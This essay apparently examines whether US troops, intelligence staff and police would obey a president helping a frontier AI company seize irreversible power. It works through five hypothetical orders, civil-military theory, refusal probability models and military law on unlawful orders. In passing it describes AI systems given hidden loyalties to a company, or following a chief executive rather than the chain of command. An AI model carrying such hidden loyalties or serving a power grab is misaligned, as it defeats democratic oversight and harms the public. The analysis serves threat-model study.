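# Would Soldiers and Spies Obey a Leader Who Backs an AI Company's Seizure of Power?

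## The question and the five test orders

In a democracy, soldiers, intelligence officers and federal police ordinarily obey leaders whom voters have chosen. This protects the public from its own army, but it also means that a leader who turns against the constitution starts out with officials who obey. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry about one version of this danger, in which an elected president or prime minister sides with a frontier AI company, a firm that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The leader uses the authority of office to help the company take power that no court, legislature or later election could take back. The person whom officials normally obey would then be giving them orders that serve the company.

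In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) sorts the ways fewer than 25 people could come to control humanity's future. One of the two largest routes is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. The ranking comes from the writer's own estimates and a simple model that also uses the writer's estimates as inputs, so it is a reason to examine the scenario but hardly a measurement of it.

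### Why the leader's backing matters

A company that tried to seize power alone would face opposition from its own government. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why a private firm is less likely than a government project to end up ruling. The state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the firm, and can take it over by force. Intelligence officers do the monitoring, and police or troops would carry out the takeover. If the leader backed the company, these same people would be told to look away or to use force against someone else.

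The alliance would also help the leader. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described to Filan the difficulties each party would face alone. A company has exclusive use of its best systems by default, but if it wanted AI inside the armed forces to serve the company, it would have to hide that loyalty from everyone who might test for it. A president can openly demand loyal systems and offer a legal argument for them, but would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get exclusive use of its AI. Davidson treats these as separate routes to a coup, but an alliance would give each party much of what it lacks.

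Ties between Washington and the companies are already close enough to make an alliance imaginable. In June 2026, President Donald Trump welcomed the idea of partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A month later, there were reports that OpenAI could give the government a 5% stake (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). An open, lawful shareholding is very different from a seizure of power, but it would give a president a reason to care which company wins. Relations can also sour. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, as a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power.

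For the people under orders, this scenario is nearly the opposite of a military coup. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide dataset of coups, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites "to unseat the sitting executive", so soldiers who join one disobey their government. In this scenario, soldiers who obey their government would be helping the president hand power to a company, and they would have to disobey to stop it.

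The leader's action here is a self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*), an unlawful seizure of power by someone who already holds office legally. Scholars disagree about how sudden it has to be. Goldsmith (2024), who compiled 147 cases from 1950 to 2022, uses the word only for rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders against the institutions that check them. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, complain that the field has many names for leaders expanding their power and little agreement on what the names cover. Their own term includes slow cases such as Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. The wider sense fits the scenario better, since a leader could spread the orders that help a company over many months without any single day looking like a coup.

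Some routes to the same end would never require an official to decide whether to obey. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an invented example. A company called Apex AI gets three of nine seats on a government council that controls all American AI development, and it also supplies the council's security systems and data analysis. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to, and no soldier in the story has been given an order worth refusing. Obedience matters when the company still needs people in government to do something for it, or to stop doing something.

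### Who takes orders from whom

Civilian control is the principle that elected leaders, not officers, decide how armed force is used. An officer may think a war foolish and say so in private, but the decision belongs to the politicians. The scenario is hard because the principle has no built-in exception for bad decisions. An officer who overrides an elected president, even for good reasons, damages the principle that keeps armies out of politics.

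In the United States, the military chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the commanders who control forces in the field, and from them down to the lowest-ranking soldiers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president but commands no troops. State governors command the National Guard, a part-time force, unless the president takes its units into federal service.

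Every member of the forces swears an oath to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the orders of the president and their officers, according to regulations and military law. Commissioned officers and civilian federal employees take the same oath as each other, which includes no promise of obedience. Davidson considers this tradition important. He told Filan that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law, and that each expects the others to feel the same.

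The people under the president's authority differ in what they can do and what they risk. Uniformed forces have the weapons and the numbers. Their members can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order, and an enlisted soldier cannot simply quit. Intelligence agencies mostly work with information. The Central Intelligence Agency has no police powers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is part of the Defense Department and employs both soldiers and civilians. Federal police make arrests and carry out searches. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does this under the attorney general and is also the main domestic intelligence service. The US Marshals, who enforce the orders of federal courts, also answer to the attorney general, and so to the president. A civilian agent or analyst can resign at any time, but a leader can often replace one more quietly than a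 general.

### Five orders

Davidson thinks, without citing a survey, that an American president would find it very hard to get active help from the military in a self-coup. He has flagrant lawbreaking in mind, and much of what a company would want from the state looks milder. The five imagined orders that follow therefore range from quiet to openly illegal, so that the answer can differ for each. The president of the United States gives all of them on behalf of one unnamed frontier AI company. Each includes a respectable reason because, as Davidson points out, leaders who gather power have needed justifications that their supporters could rally behind.

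1. An intelligence agency must stop reporting on the company. Agencies have ordinary grounds for watching such a firm, since foreign spies want its technology and government networks may run its software. The stated reason could be that the reports keep leaking. A director and a few analysts might be the only people who know.

2. A security office must give company staff access to classified systems. Normally an outsider needs a background check and a specific need for the information, and career officials decide both. The president wants the checks waived because the country is in a race with China and the paperwork takes months. Company staff could then read what the government knows about their employer, and could install their own tools where officials do their work.

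3. Troops must guard the company's data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which its AI runs, against protesters and state police. Guarding a building is dull, familiar duty. The state police are the difficulty. They may arrive with a warrant from a state judge, and then two sets of armed public servants face each other at the fence, each with orders.

4. Troops must seize a rival firm's computers and hold its staff without a warrant. The president says that foreign agents have penetrated the rival. Seizing it would remove a competitor and also a safeguard: Davidson argues that two separate AI developers could examine each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and that the armed forces could use one firm's AI to shut down another's. With the rival gone, few outsiders would have the skill to check.

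5. Forces must ignore a court ruling against the company and keep the legislature from meeting. The president calls both an emergency measure. Closing parliament is one of the classic signs of a leader's takeover, according to *Incumbent takeovers*, and in Washington it would probably mean confronting the Capitol Police, who work for Congress.

At first sight, orders 1 and 2 seem to be what lawyers might call lawful but corrosive, because they have some legal basis but help to disable a check on power. Order 5 looks manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would know it is illegal. The legality of orders 3 and 4 depends on facts that the soldiers at the scene may not have.

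The orders differ in how much active participation they need, as well as in legality. Order 1 requires people to do nothing, so an indifferent analyst who goes home has complied. Orders 3 and 4 need hundreds of people to turn up with vehicles and weapons, so indifference hinders them. Order 5 has a passive part and an active part. Ignoring a ruling takes no effort, but keeping several hundred legislators out of a building takes a cordon that holds while being filmed.

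The orders also affect one another. If the intelligence agency has stopped reporting and the company's software runs in the security office, the colonel who receives order 4 will find it harder to learn whether the story about foreign agents is true. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) warns that if one company pulled well ahead of the others, the police and the military could come to rely on it entirely, and its AI might follow the chief executive instead of the chain of command. This could happen without a president's help, but a president who gave orders 1 and 2 would bring it closer.

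### What an official can do

Officials have many options between carrying out an order and mutiny. The mildest is to advise against the order. A general might ask for it in writing, or send it to a judge advocate, a military lawyer who advises commanders on whether orders are legal. Many officials who think an order is wrong would go no further than this, and would carry out the order after objecting.

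Others would delay by asking for clarification, reading the instruction narrowly, or saying that the right unit is on leave. Officials can also report what they know to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional committee, or leak it to a journalist, which may be a crime if the material is classified. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) writes about dictators whose subordinates shirk, lie, leak and conspire. The same behavior could be a safeguard in a democracy, at least while the leader still needs people to carry out orders.

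Resignation and refusal are more visible. An official who resigns keeps a clear conscience and can speak afterwards, but the president chooses the replacement. An official who refuses stays in the job and forces the president to find someone else or back down, but risks dismissal or, for a soldier, a court-martial. How much either accomplishes depends heavily on whether the next person down the line does the same.

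The last possibility is to act against the leader, for instance by sending troops to protect the legislature against the president's wishes, or by arresting the president. Only politicians can lawfully remove an American president. Congress can impeach and convict, or the vice president and cabinet can declare the president unable to serve. Officers who removed the president themselves would be carrying out a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, whatever their motives.

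Each person's choice usually depends on what they expect others to do. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, describes how coup plotters sometimes gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present has already agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support the coup. A sitting president begins with that advantage, because officials already expect one another to obey. An official who would gladly refuse alongside others may therefore comply.

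No elected leader has yet given orders like these for an AI company, so any forecast has to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence includes theories of civilian control, the law on refusing orders, and what soldiers tell researchers they would do. It also includes the conduct of American officials under pressure in 2020 and again in 2025–26, of armies abroad when their countries' leaders attempted self-coups, and of governments that have used force to support a private company. Writers on AI also use scenario studies to consider the possibility that machines will replace some of the people who might refuse.

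## Theories of why armed forces obey elected leaders

Most theories of civilian control try to explain why generals do not seize power. In 1996 the American political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying puzzle: a society that fears its enemies creates armed forces for protection, and then has reason to fear those forces. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, reversed the puzzle. In his version, elected officials use the armed forces to secure their own political survival on the pretext of security, and officers wonder whether to protect the public from their superiors. A president's alliance with an AI company would be a case of Maurer's puzzle. Scholars developed the main theories with Feaver's puzzle in mind, so their implications for this case are not obvious.

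### Neutral professionals

The classic theory comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which American war colleges still teach. Huntington proposed that politicians decide when to use force and for what purpose, while officers plan and run the operations with little interference and, in return, stay out of politics entirely. He called this objective control and thought it would keep an army both obedient and good at fighting. He saw officers as professionals, like doctors, with a special skill and a duty to society, and he wanted them "politically sterile and neutral". Many scholars still agree, according to the legal scholar Fissell (2026).

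*Agency Theory*, an article comparing Huntington with later theorists, quotes his view that professional officers carry out the wishes of "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". In his view, a soldier who expected a politician's choice of war to end in national catastrophe would say so and then make the best of it. Huntington left disputes about legality to judges, and thought that officers should otherwise lean heavily toward the politician's opinion.

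Maurer, a former army lawyer, applies a strict reading of Huntington's theory to an imagined case in which a president orders a general and an admiral to use troops at home. The order looks lawful, but they believe it will violate citizens' rights. On this reading, they should presume the order is lawful, say nothing about its wisdom to journalists or Congress, offer the president workable options and diligently carry out whichever one he picks. Their sense that the order conflicts with their oath would not change these duties.

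A strict Huntingtonian army would obey until a court ruled against an order, because Huntington left the question of legality to judges. This would give an AI company most of what it wanted from the five test orders. The agency would stop reporting on the company, the security office would let its staff in, and troops would guard its data centres. Even order 4, the seizure of a rival firm, would probably go ahead, because no court would have ruled by the time of the raid and soldiers would give the president's story about foreign agents the benefit of the doubt. Order 5 is different because a judge has already ruled. Waiting for a ruling therefore helps a company that can move faster than litigation.

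*Agency Theory* points out that Huntington's reasoning is partly circular. He defines a professional officer partly by willingness to obey civilians, so professionalism cannot explain why officers obey. The circularity disappears if officers obey in exchange for autonomy. They would then resist most when company staff interfered with their work, as order 2 might allow, and would have less reason to object to an order that did greater constitutional harm but left their autonomy alone.

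His theory also covers only officers, but orders 1 and 2 would go largely to civilians. Rosa Brooks (2025), a law professor who has held senior posts in the Defense Department, argues more broadly that people who worry about civilian control assume the military is the main institution able to subvert democracy by raw power. She thinks recent events have disproved this assumption, and she counts AI among the newer means of mass coercion.

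### Soldiers who share society's values

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz argued instead that officers would obey civilians because they shared many of the same values. He thought war and peace were becoming harder to tell apart and armies were becoming more like police forces, so officers had to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served.

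On this account, troops would resist an order that violated the country's beliefs. This is reassuring if the country is united against the company, but it may not be. An elected president has millions of supporters, some of whom serve in the armed forces. Even views on whether generals should defer to politicians are partisan. Dunlap (2023) cites research by Krebs, Ralston and Rapport which found that partisanship deeply shapes how Americans see the roles of civilian officials and officers.

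Soldiers' values can also change. In War on the Rocks, a site for national security debate, Peter Mitchell draws on the sociologist James Burk to argue that if liberal democracy declined, military professionalism would survive but come to reflect the new culture. A president who spent two years persuading voters that only one company could protect them from China would be persuading soldiers too.

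### Obedience as a calculation

American officers have often been less obedient than the professional officers Huntington described. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, recount how General Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly opposed intervention in Bosnia while politicians were still debating it. Friction between officers and politicians also increased after the Soviet threat had gone, although Huntington's theory implied that it would ease.

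Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains military obedience and disobedience with a model from economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent and cannot watch everything the agent does. Elected leaders are the principals and the armed forces are the agents. An agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it pursues other goals, no matter how much effort it puts in. Shirking includes leaking a plan, delaying it, or exaggerating how many troops it would need. By this definition, a general who refused an elected leader's order to help a company take over the country would also be shirking.

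Officers obey when obeying is worth more to them than doing what they prefer, after allowing for the risk of punishment. Sulmasy and Yoo state the rule in words. In symbols it is:

W > S − (d × p × c)

W is the value of obeying, and S is the value of following one's own preference. The chance of discovery is d, the chance of punishment after discovery is p, and c is the loss the punishment would cause.

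Suppose a general receives order 4 and thinks it wrong. The numbers here are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. Obeying is worth 4 to her. Openly refusing is worth 10 before any punishment, but the president is certain to notice and has a 50% chance of punishing her, which would subtract 20. Refusing is therefore worth 10 − (1 × 0.5 × 20), or 0, which is less than obeying. She could also delay by asking for clarification. Delay might only postpone the raid, so it is worth 7 before any punishment, but the president has just a 20% chance of noticing. Delaying is therefore worth 7 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 20), or 5, so she chooses it over obeying.

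The general's choice depends on how well the president can watch and punish her. If the president were so weak that p fell to 0.1, open refusal would be worth 8 and delay 6.6, so she would refuse outright. Better surveillance would make her more likely to obey. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) describes officers who see their autonomy disappearing as civilians gain new ways of watching them. If the company's software raised the chance of catching a delay to 90%, delay would be worth −2 and the general would carry out the raid. Order 2, which lets company staff install their own tools, could therefore weaken resistance to order 4. Order 1 is hard to evade even without such tools, because a leak would have only a few possible sources.

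Whether a president would punish defiance depends partly on how much the issue matters to him. Bessner and Lorber (2012) drew this conclusion in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* from two cases: General Douglas MacArthur's insubordination under Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Powell's resistance to Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman fired MacArthur, but according to Sulmasy and Yoo, Clinton was too weak on military matters to remove Powell. A president who had staked his position on one AI company would care a great deal about the issue and so would be more likely to punish officers who defied him.

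The model does not determine how much the general values her oath. Feaver counts honor among the things officers want, and if it raised S from 10 to 30, she would refuse at any of the punishments above. Maurer objects that the model treats many individuals as one rational actor and ignores personal relationships, though he grants that Feaver never meant it as advice to generals. The punishment term also has a weak foundation, because Feaver himself says that the power to punish rests on the military's willingness to accept punishment. A president who loses the people needed to bring charges and sit on the court-martial also loses most of the threat of punishment that keeps the others in line.

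### The right to be wrong

Feaver thinks officers should obey even foolish policies. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he writes, because citizens are entitled to decide through their representatives, even on matters that experts understand better. The historian Richard Kohn takes a similar view. In *Dissent*, a lecture to Marine officers, he called speaking up a moral obligation if officers do it privately and inside the organization, but he also said that civilian control "admits of no disobedience".

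Kohn was somewhat less strict about decisions in the field. He told the Marines about an Air Force major in Vietnam who twice refused to mark a village for bombing because he believed the people in it were innocent. The commanding general heard the major out and put him back on flying duty. Kohn left his audience to decide whether the major was right.

Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, wanted officers to have more latitude than this. In *Breaking Ranks* (2010) he argued that they have moral autonomy and must disobey an order likely to harm the country or the armed forces, unless its benefits clearly outweigh the harm. Kohn called the article an attack on military professionalism. Milburn answered in War on the Rocks that he had never wanted officers to escape the consequences of disobedience, and that the risk to their careers would stop them from disobeying lightly. That is a fair reply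 when the question is a bad war, but in the AI scenario the same risk would also deter officers whose objections were sound.

The right to be wrong belongs to the public, and leaders exercise it on the public's behalf. If a leader makes a wrong decision about a war, voters can still choose someone else. A decision that gave a company power no later election could take back would end that right, so Feaver's reasoning does not cover order 5. But each of the earlier orders looks like an ordinary mistake that the next president could reverse, so an officer who respects the right to be wrong will obey them at the stage when stopping the company would be easiest.

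### Several masters

The US Constitution puts the armed forces under more than one authority. Congress raises and funds them, writes their rules and decides whether to authorize war. The president is commander in chief, a title the Constitution never defines. Courts rule on disputes about what the law allows. Officers swear their oath to the Constitution, so the oath does not settle which of these authorities to follow when they disagree.

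Someone who obeys the president can therefore be disobeying another lawful authority. The conflict is plain in order 5, where the president's command contradicts a court ruling. In order 3 it arises when state police arrive at the data centre with a judge's warrant. Order 1 could create it less visibly, if a congressional committee asked the agency what it knew about the company. Lee (2025) argues in *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End* that scholars have encouraged officers to overlook such conflicts. These scholars write mostly about presidents and senior generals, and few mention the courts. Many officers conclude that obeying the president satisfies the oath.

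Civilian control is normally weaker when the military answers to more than one authority. Sulmasy and Yoo cite the political scientist Deborah Avant, who argues that civilians control the military more firmly in Britain than in the United States because a parliamentary system merges the executive and the legislature. An American general can play one branch against the other. In the scenario, this division would be useful, since a general who told Congress about the raid might gain protectors there. A prime minister with a solid majority would have less to fear from such a disclosure, because he already leads the legislature.

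Rival masters can also discourage obedience by threatening punishment. Suppose the general in the example saw a 30% chance that a later government would punish her for taking part in the raid, and that punishment again counted as a loss of 20. The value of obeying would fall by 6, to −2, so even open refusal, at 0, would be better. The president could reduce her fear by promising pardons for federal crimes. The threat is weakest for those who expect the company to succeed permanently, because they would expect no later government to be able to punish them.

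Maurer sees some promise in comparing generals to lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, an organization's lawyer serves the organization itself, and must act in its interest if an executive breaks the law in a way likely to do it substantial injury. A general might likewise owe duties to the office of the president and not to the person who holds it. But Maurer thinks only a statute could protect generals who acted on this idea from prosecution, at least where the order looked lawful. Congress might not be much help in the moment either. If the president's party controls it and says nothing, officers who answer to both branches will hear only from the president until a court rules.

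### When the leader is the threat

Risa Brooks (2020), a political scientist, argued in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* that Huntington's neutrality can blind officers to the effects of their actions. Officers who believe that professionals are by definition apolitical have little reason to look beyond their own nonpartisan intentions and ask whether what they do helps one side. Such an officer could guard the company's data centres and believe that he had stayed out of politics. Brooks adds that the armed forces as an organization have no effective way to respond to a president who treats them as a political ally. *Military Politics*, an academic book, describes the field as ill-equipped to explain what would have been an appropriate response to events like the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

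Carrie Lee takes this criticism further. She argues that democracies rarely collapse overnight and that officers take part in each step, so she thinks Mitchell was wrong to ask what military service would look like if Americans woke up in an illiberal state. In her view, officers owe obedience to civilians because the Constitution requires it, and their profession's legitimacy depends on that of the government it serves. Huntington's theory tells officers to obey whoever holds legitimate authority, which gives them little guidance while a lawfully elected leader is destroying the source of that authority.

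Lee calls outright disobedience the form of resistance most damaging to democracy and would reserve it for unlawful orders. For lawful orders that undermine the Constitution, she suggests that officers decide on their red lines in advance and that the profession become more willing to accept public resignations. Feaver has called resignation in protest a cure worse than the disease. His book *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses the work of James Golby, who looked for real cases in which it would have been justified and found no plausible one. Both were writing about policy disputes, whereas Lee argues that officers now face something worse.

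MacArthur's career shows the danger of going beyond Lee. After Truman fired him, he told the Massachusetts legislature that soldiers owed their primary allegiance to the country and its Constitution, not to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive Branch". An officer resisting a president who had sided with an AI company could use almost the same words, but MacArthur was defending his defiance of an elected president over how to fight the Korean War. Officers who have only lost a policy dispute can also invoke a principle that lets conscientious officers refuse orders.

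Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, considers Lee's worry alongside a warning from Brooks, Golby and Heidi Urben about officers who pick and choose among lawful orders. As a compromise, he proposes that an officer with a credible constitutional concern put it in writing to the commander and copy an inspector general, while the commander still decides whether to go ahead. Each officer may see only part of a larger pattern, and the written records let someone else piece it together. This procedure suits lawful but corrosive orders such as 1 and 2, but it would not stop them. The records are also useful only if an independent official reads them in time, and a president can dismiss inspectors general.

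### Replacements and links

The theories describe one person's choice, but whether an order succeeds also depends on how many people have to comply and how easily the leader can replace those who refuse. Two simple models, again with invented numbers, show how much these factors matter.

Suppose the order needs one signature, as order 1 might. If each person who holds the office refuses with probability r, and the leader can try n people in turn, all of them refuse with probability rⁿ and someone complies with probability 1 − rⁿ. If 80% of candidates would refuse, the leader has a 49% chance of success after three people and 67% after five. Refusal reliably blocks the order only if it is nearly universal, since even at 95% the leader has a 23% chance after five people.

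Suppose an order succeeds only if k people all comply, and each independently refuses with probability q. The order then succeeds with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 5%, an order that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of success, although almost everyone is willing, while one that needs three people has an 86% chance. AI that did the work of some of the 50 would make the order more likely to succeed.

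The 8% would be much higher if the leader could replace people who refuse or do without them. If the leader could replace each refuser once, with someone equally likely to refuse, the chance would rise to 88%. If the operation could spare any five of its 50 people, the chance would be 96%. A cordon around the Capitol could still work without five of its soldiers, but perhaps not without the few officers who know how to deploy it.

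The weakest assumption in both models is that people decide independently. Officials watch one another, which is why Singh treats coups as problems of coordination. If all the candidates for an office thought alike, trying five would be no better than trying one, and the leader's chance would be 20% instead of 67%. But a leader can pick candidates who are more likely to obey. Sulmasy and Yoo list promoting officers who share civilians' preferences among the ordinary tools of control. If the first candidate had an 80% chance of refusing, the second 40% and the third 20%, the leader would succeed within three attempts 94% of the time.

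When many people have to comply, shared opinion can help the leader. For example, people might see the order as routine nine times out of ten, with 1% refusing, and be alarmed one time in ten, with 41% refusing. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but the order succeeds about 54% of the time, compared with 8% if each person decided independently. The alarm would probably come from something everyone can see at once, such as a court ruling or a general's public refusal. Order 5 would almost certainly come with such an event, while order 1, known to a director and a few analysts, probably would not.

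## What the law requires of someone given an order

People who cannot consult one another may still refuse the same order if they all know a rule that forbids obeying it. American military law has such a rule, but it covers very few orders. For most other orders, a soldier with doubts runs a much greater legal risk by refusing than by obeying.

### The duty to obey

Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code Congress wrote for the armed forces, makes it a crime to willfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. According to the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a guide for lawyers who advise troops, prosecutors must prove that the accused received the command, knew it came from a superior officer, and deliberately defied it. The command must also require a specific act, so telling a soldier to "obey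 the law" does not count. The maximum punishment is five years' confinement, loss of all pay and a dishonorable discharge, or death in wartime.

Article 92 covers orders that reach people less directly. Disobeying a general order, which the president or a senior commander publishes for a whole force or command, carries up to two years in confinement, and ignorance of the order is no defense. Disobeying any other lawful order carries up to six months if the accused knew about it. The article also punishes dereliction of duty, which includes doing a job badly on purpose. An officer who disliked order 2 and deliberately neglected the company's paperwork could therefore commit a crime without openly refusing. Ineptitude is not a crime, though, and a prosecutor might struggle to distinguish it from deliberate neglect.

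Coordinating with others would make refusal effective, but it is also riskier than refusing alone. Under Article 94, people who refuse orders together, intending to override lawful military authority, commit mutiny, which can carry the death penalty. So can failing to report a mutiny. If the colonel who receives order 4 called other colonels to ask whether they would refuse with her, and a judge later found the order lawful, those calls would be evidence for one of the most serious charges in the code.

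All these crimes require the order, or the authority behind it, to be lawful. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rulebook for military trials, allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates who disobey do so at their own risk. This inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Similarly, under the Defense Department's law of war manual, troops have no duty to screen orders for questionable points of law.

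An order can also be unlawful because the officer had no authority to give it or because it has nothing to do with military duty. Article 90 does not punish someone for disobeying an order whose sole object is "some private end", such as a captain's order that a private paint the captain's house. This exception probably would not cover a president's order to guard an AI company's buildings, because the president would cite the race with China, and an order with even one public purpose does not have a private end as its sole object.

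### My Lai and the duty to refuse

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting a veteran enemy battalion and found unarmed people who did not resist. Lieutenant William Calley's platoon gathered them into groups, and Calley and Private Paul Meadlo shot them. Another private, James Dursi, refused to join in, and a soldier named Robert Maples refused to give Calley his machine gun. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. He testified that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone in the village, but the captain denied giving that order.

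The U.S. Court of Military Appeals, in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), upheld Calley's conviction. The trial judge had told the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, that any order to kill unresisting captives was illegal. The remaining question was whether Calley should have known this. A soldier who obeys an illegal order is excused unless he knew it was illegal or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

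Calley's lawyers asked for a more lenient test, under which obeying an order was a crime only if the order was so plainly illegal that a person of "the commonest understanding" would see it. They argued that the stricter "ordinary sense" test was unfair to slow-witted soldiers, who risked death for disobeying in wartime and an equally severe punishment for obeying. The court replied that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known that he could not kill these people. But it accepted that nobody in combat can make "a refined legal judgment" on a question that lawyers dispute. The "ordinary sense" test is now in the Manual for Courts-Martial.

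Later decisions kept the duty to refuse narrow. In 1995 the same court, by then called the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, ruled in the case of Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an army doctor who had refused to serve in the Gulf War. It held that the duty applies only when an order requires "a positive act that constitutes a crime" and is beyond any rational doubt outside the commander's power. Order 1 requires no positive act, so a military analyst whose director told her to stop reporting on the company would have no duty to refuse under this definition, whatever she suspected.

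Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that the Uniform Code of Military Justice has no separate crime of obeying an unlawful order. Prosecutors charge people who obey a criminal order with the underlying crime, such as murder. Someone who obeys an unlawful order without committing such a crime faces almost no legal risk, even if obeying helps disable a check on power.

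### Refusing and being wrong

In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, learned that his battalion would join a United Nations peacekeeping mission in Macedonia and wear a UN beret and shoulder patch. He doubted that this was legal. He gave his commanders a written statement, visited members of Congress, and then reported for formation in his ordinary uniform. Two hours later his commander offered him a second chance, and he refused again. A court-martial sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

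In *United States v. Michael G. New* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld New's conviction for disobeying an order to wear UN insignia. It held that the military judge decides whether an order is lawful, and the panel, or military jury, decides only whether the accused disobeyed it. The majority reasoned that higher courts can correct a judge, whereas separate panels might reach contradictory verdicts about orders vital to national security. Judge Sullivan thought the panel should have decided whether the order was lawful, but agreed that it was.

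The accused has to show that the order was unlawful, and cannot rely on a personal reading of the law. New also argued that President Clinton had deployed the troops illegally. The court refused to consider this because it regarded the president's use of the armed forces as a political question, not one for judges. A soldier who refused to guard the company's data centre could therefore argue that the commander had no authority to give that order, but a court would probably refuse to consider whether the president was helping the company to seize power.

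However, the court in a Vietnam-era case recognized that an order that looks valid can be illegal because it stems from an unlawful command higher up. Its example was an army regulation that violated a Defense Department directive. A lawyer can prove a conflict between two documents much more easily than they can prove a president's motive.

A colonel on the panel at New's trial had sent a captain on the same mission. Defense counsel asked whether that put him at odds with the accused. He said he did not think about it like that: "I fill squares based on the taskings." The court saw no bias in this and observed that officers give and receive orders all the time. His answer also illustrates how a president's order might pass through a headquarters without anyone examining it.

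The law is strict about disobedience because a rule that excused every sincere objector would excuse those with bad reasons as well as good ones. Terry Lakin, an army doctor, refused to deploy because he doubted that Barack Obama had been born in the United States. Captain Lawrence Rockwood, serving in Haiti, feared for inmates of the national penitentiary and went to inspect it himself when his superiors would not do so at once. Courts-martial convicted both, though Rockwood's motive was more sympathetic.

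| What the order turns out to be | Someone who obeyed | Someone who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Committed no crime | Guilty of disobedience, however sincere |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defense, unless he or she knew | Not guilty, but must persuade the judge |
| Obviously criminal | Guilty of the underlying crime | Not guilty |

The middle row matters most for the AI scenario. Someone who obeys an unlawful order is protected if they honestly believed it was lawful, but someone who refuses an order is protected only if it was in fact unlawful.

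These rules apply equally to officers and enlisted troops, although only the enlisted oath promises obedience, and even that promise covers only lawful orders. Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general whom Maurer quotes, thinks the lack of such a promise in the officer's oath makes officers "constitutional circuit breakers", whose job is to judge an order before they pass it on. That professional expectation would not be a defense at a court-martial. Rank does have some legal weight, since Calley's judge told the panel to consider his rank, education and training in deciding whether he knew that the order was illegal. A general with a legal staff would find it hard to plead ignorance.

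A soldier who doubts an order has safer choices than refusing it. The judges in New's case quoted an earlier opinion that listed a formal complaint against a commander, a report to an inspector general, and a letter to Congress, which a commander may not punish. The Orders Project suggests asking whether a doubtful order has a lawful reading. In its example, a leader who receives an order to shoot protesters in the legs instead tells subordinates to "demonstrate firmness within the limits of the law". This works when the order has a lawful version, but there is no obvious one for an order to detain a rival company's staff without a warrant.

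### When lawyers have approved the order

The Office of Legal Counsel is a Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. Courts do not have to follow them, but most orders never reach a court. An opinion that approves an order gives everyone below the president a reason to think the order is lawful. It also makes prosecution unlikely, since the department would be charging people who had relied on its own advice. The Orders Project lists the effect of such opinions on an order's lawfulness among the questions a soldier's lawyer has to consider, but gives no settled answer.

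The clearest recent example began in September 2025, when American forces started destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. By the end of September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people (Klasfeld 2026, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*). Maurer reports that nearly all the outside experts who commented, including former military lawyers, thought the strikes were illegal. The administration relied on an Office of Legal Counsel opinion that it kept secret.

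On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected most of the government's reasons for secrecy and ordered it to show him the memo. He found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" (quoted in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026, from the American Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups that sued for its release). The military had therefore carried out lethal operations for a year based on legal reasoning that the public could not examine.

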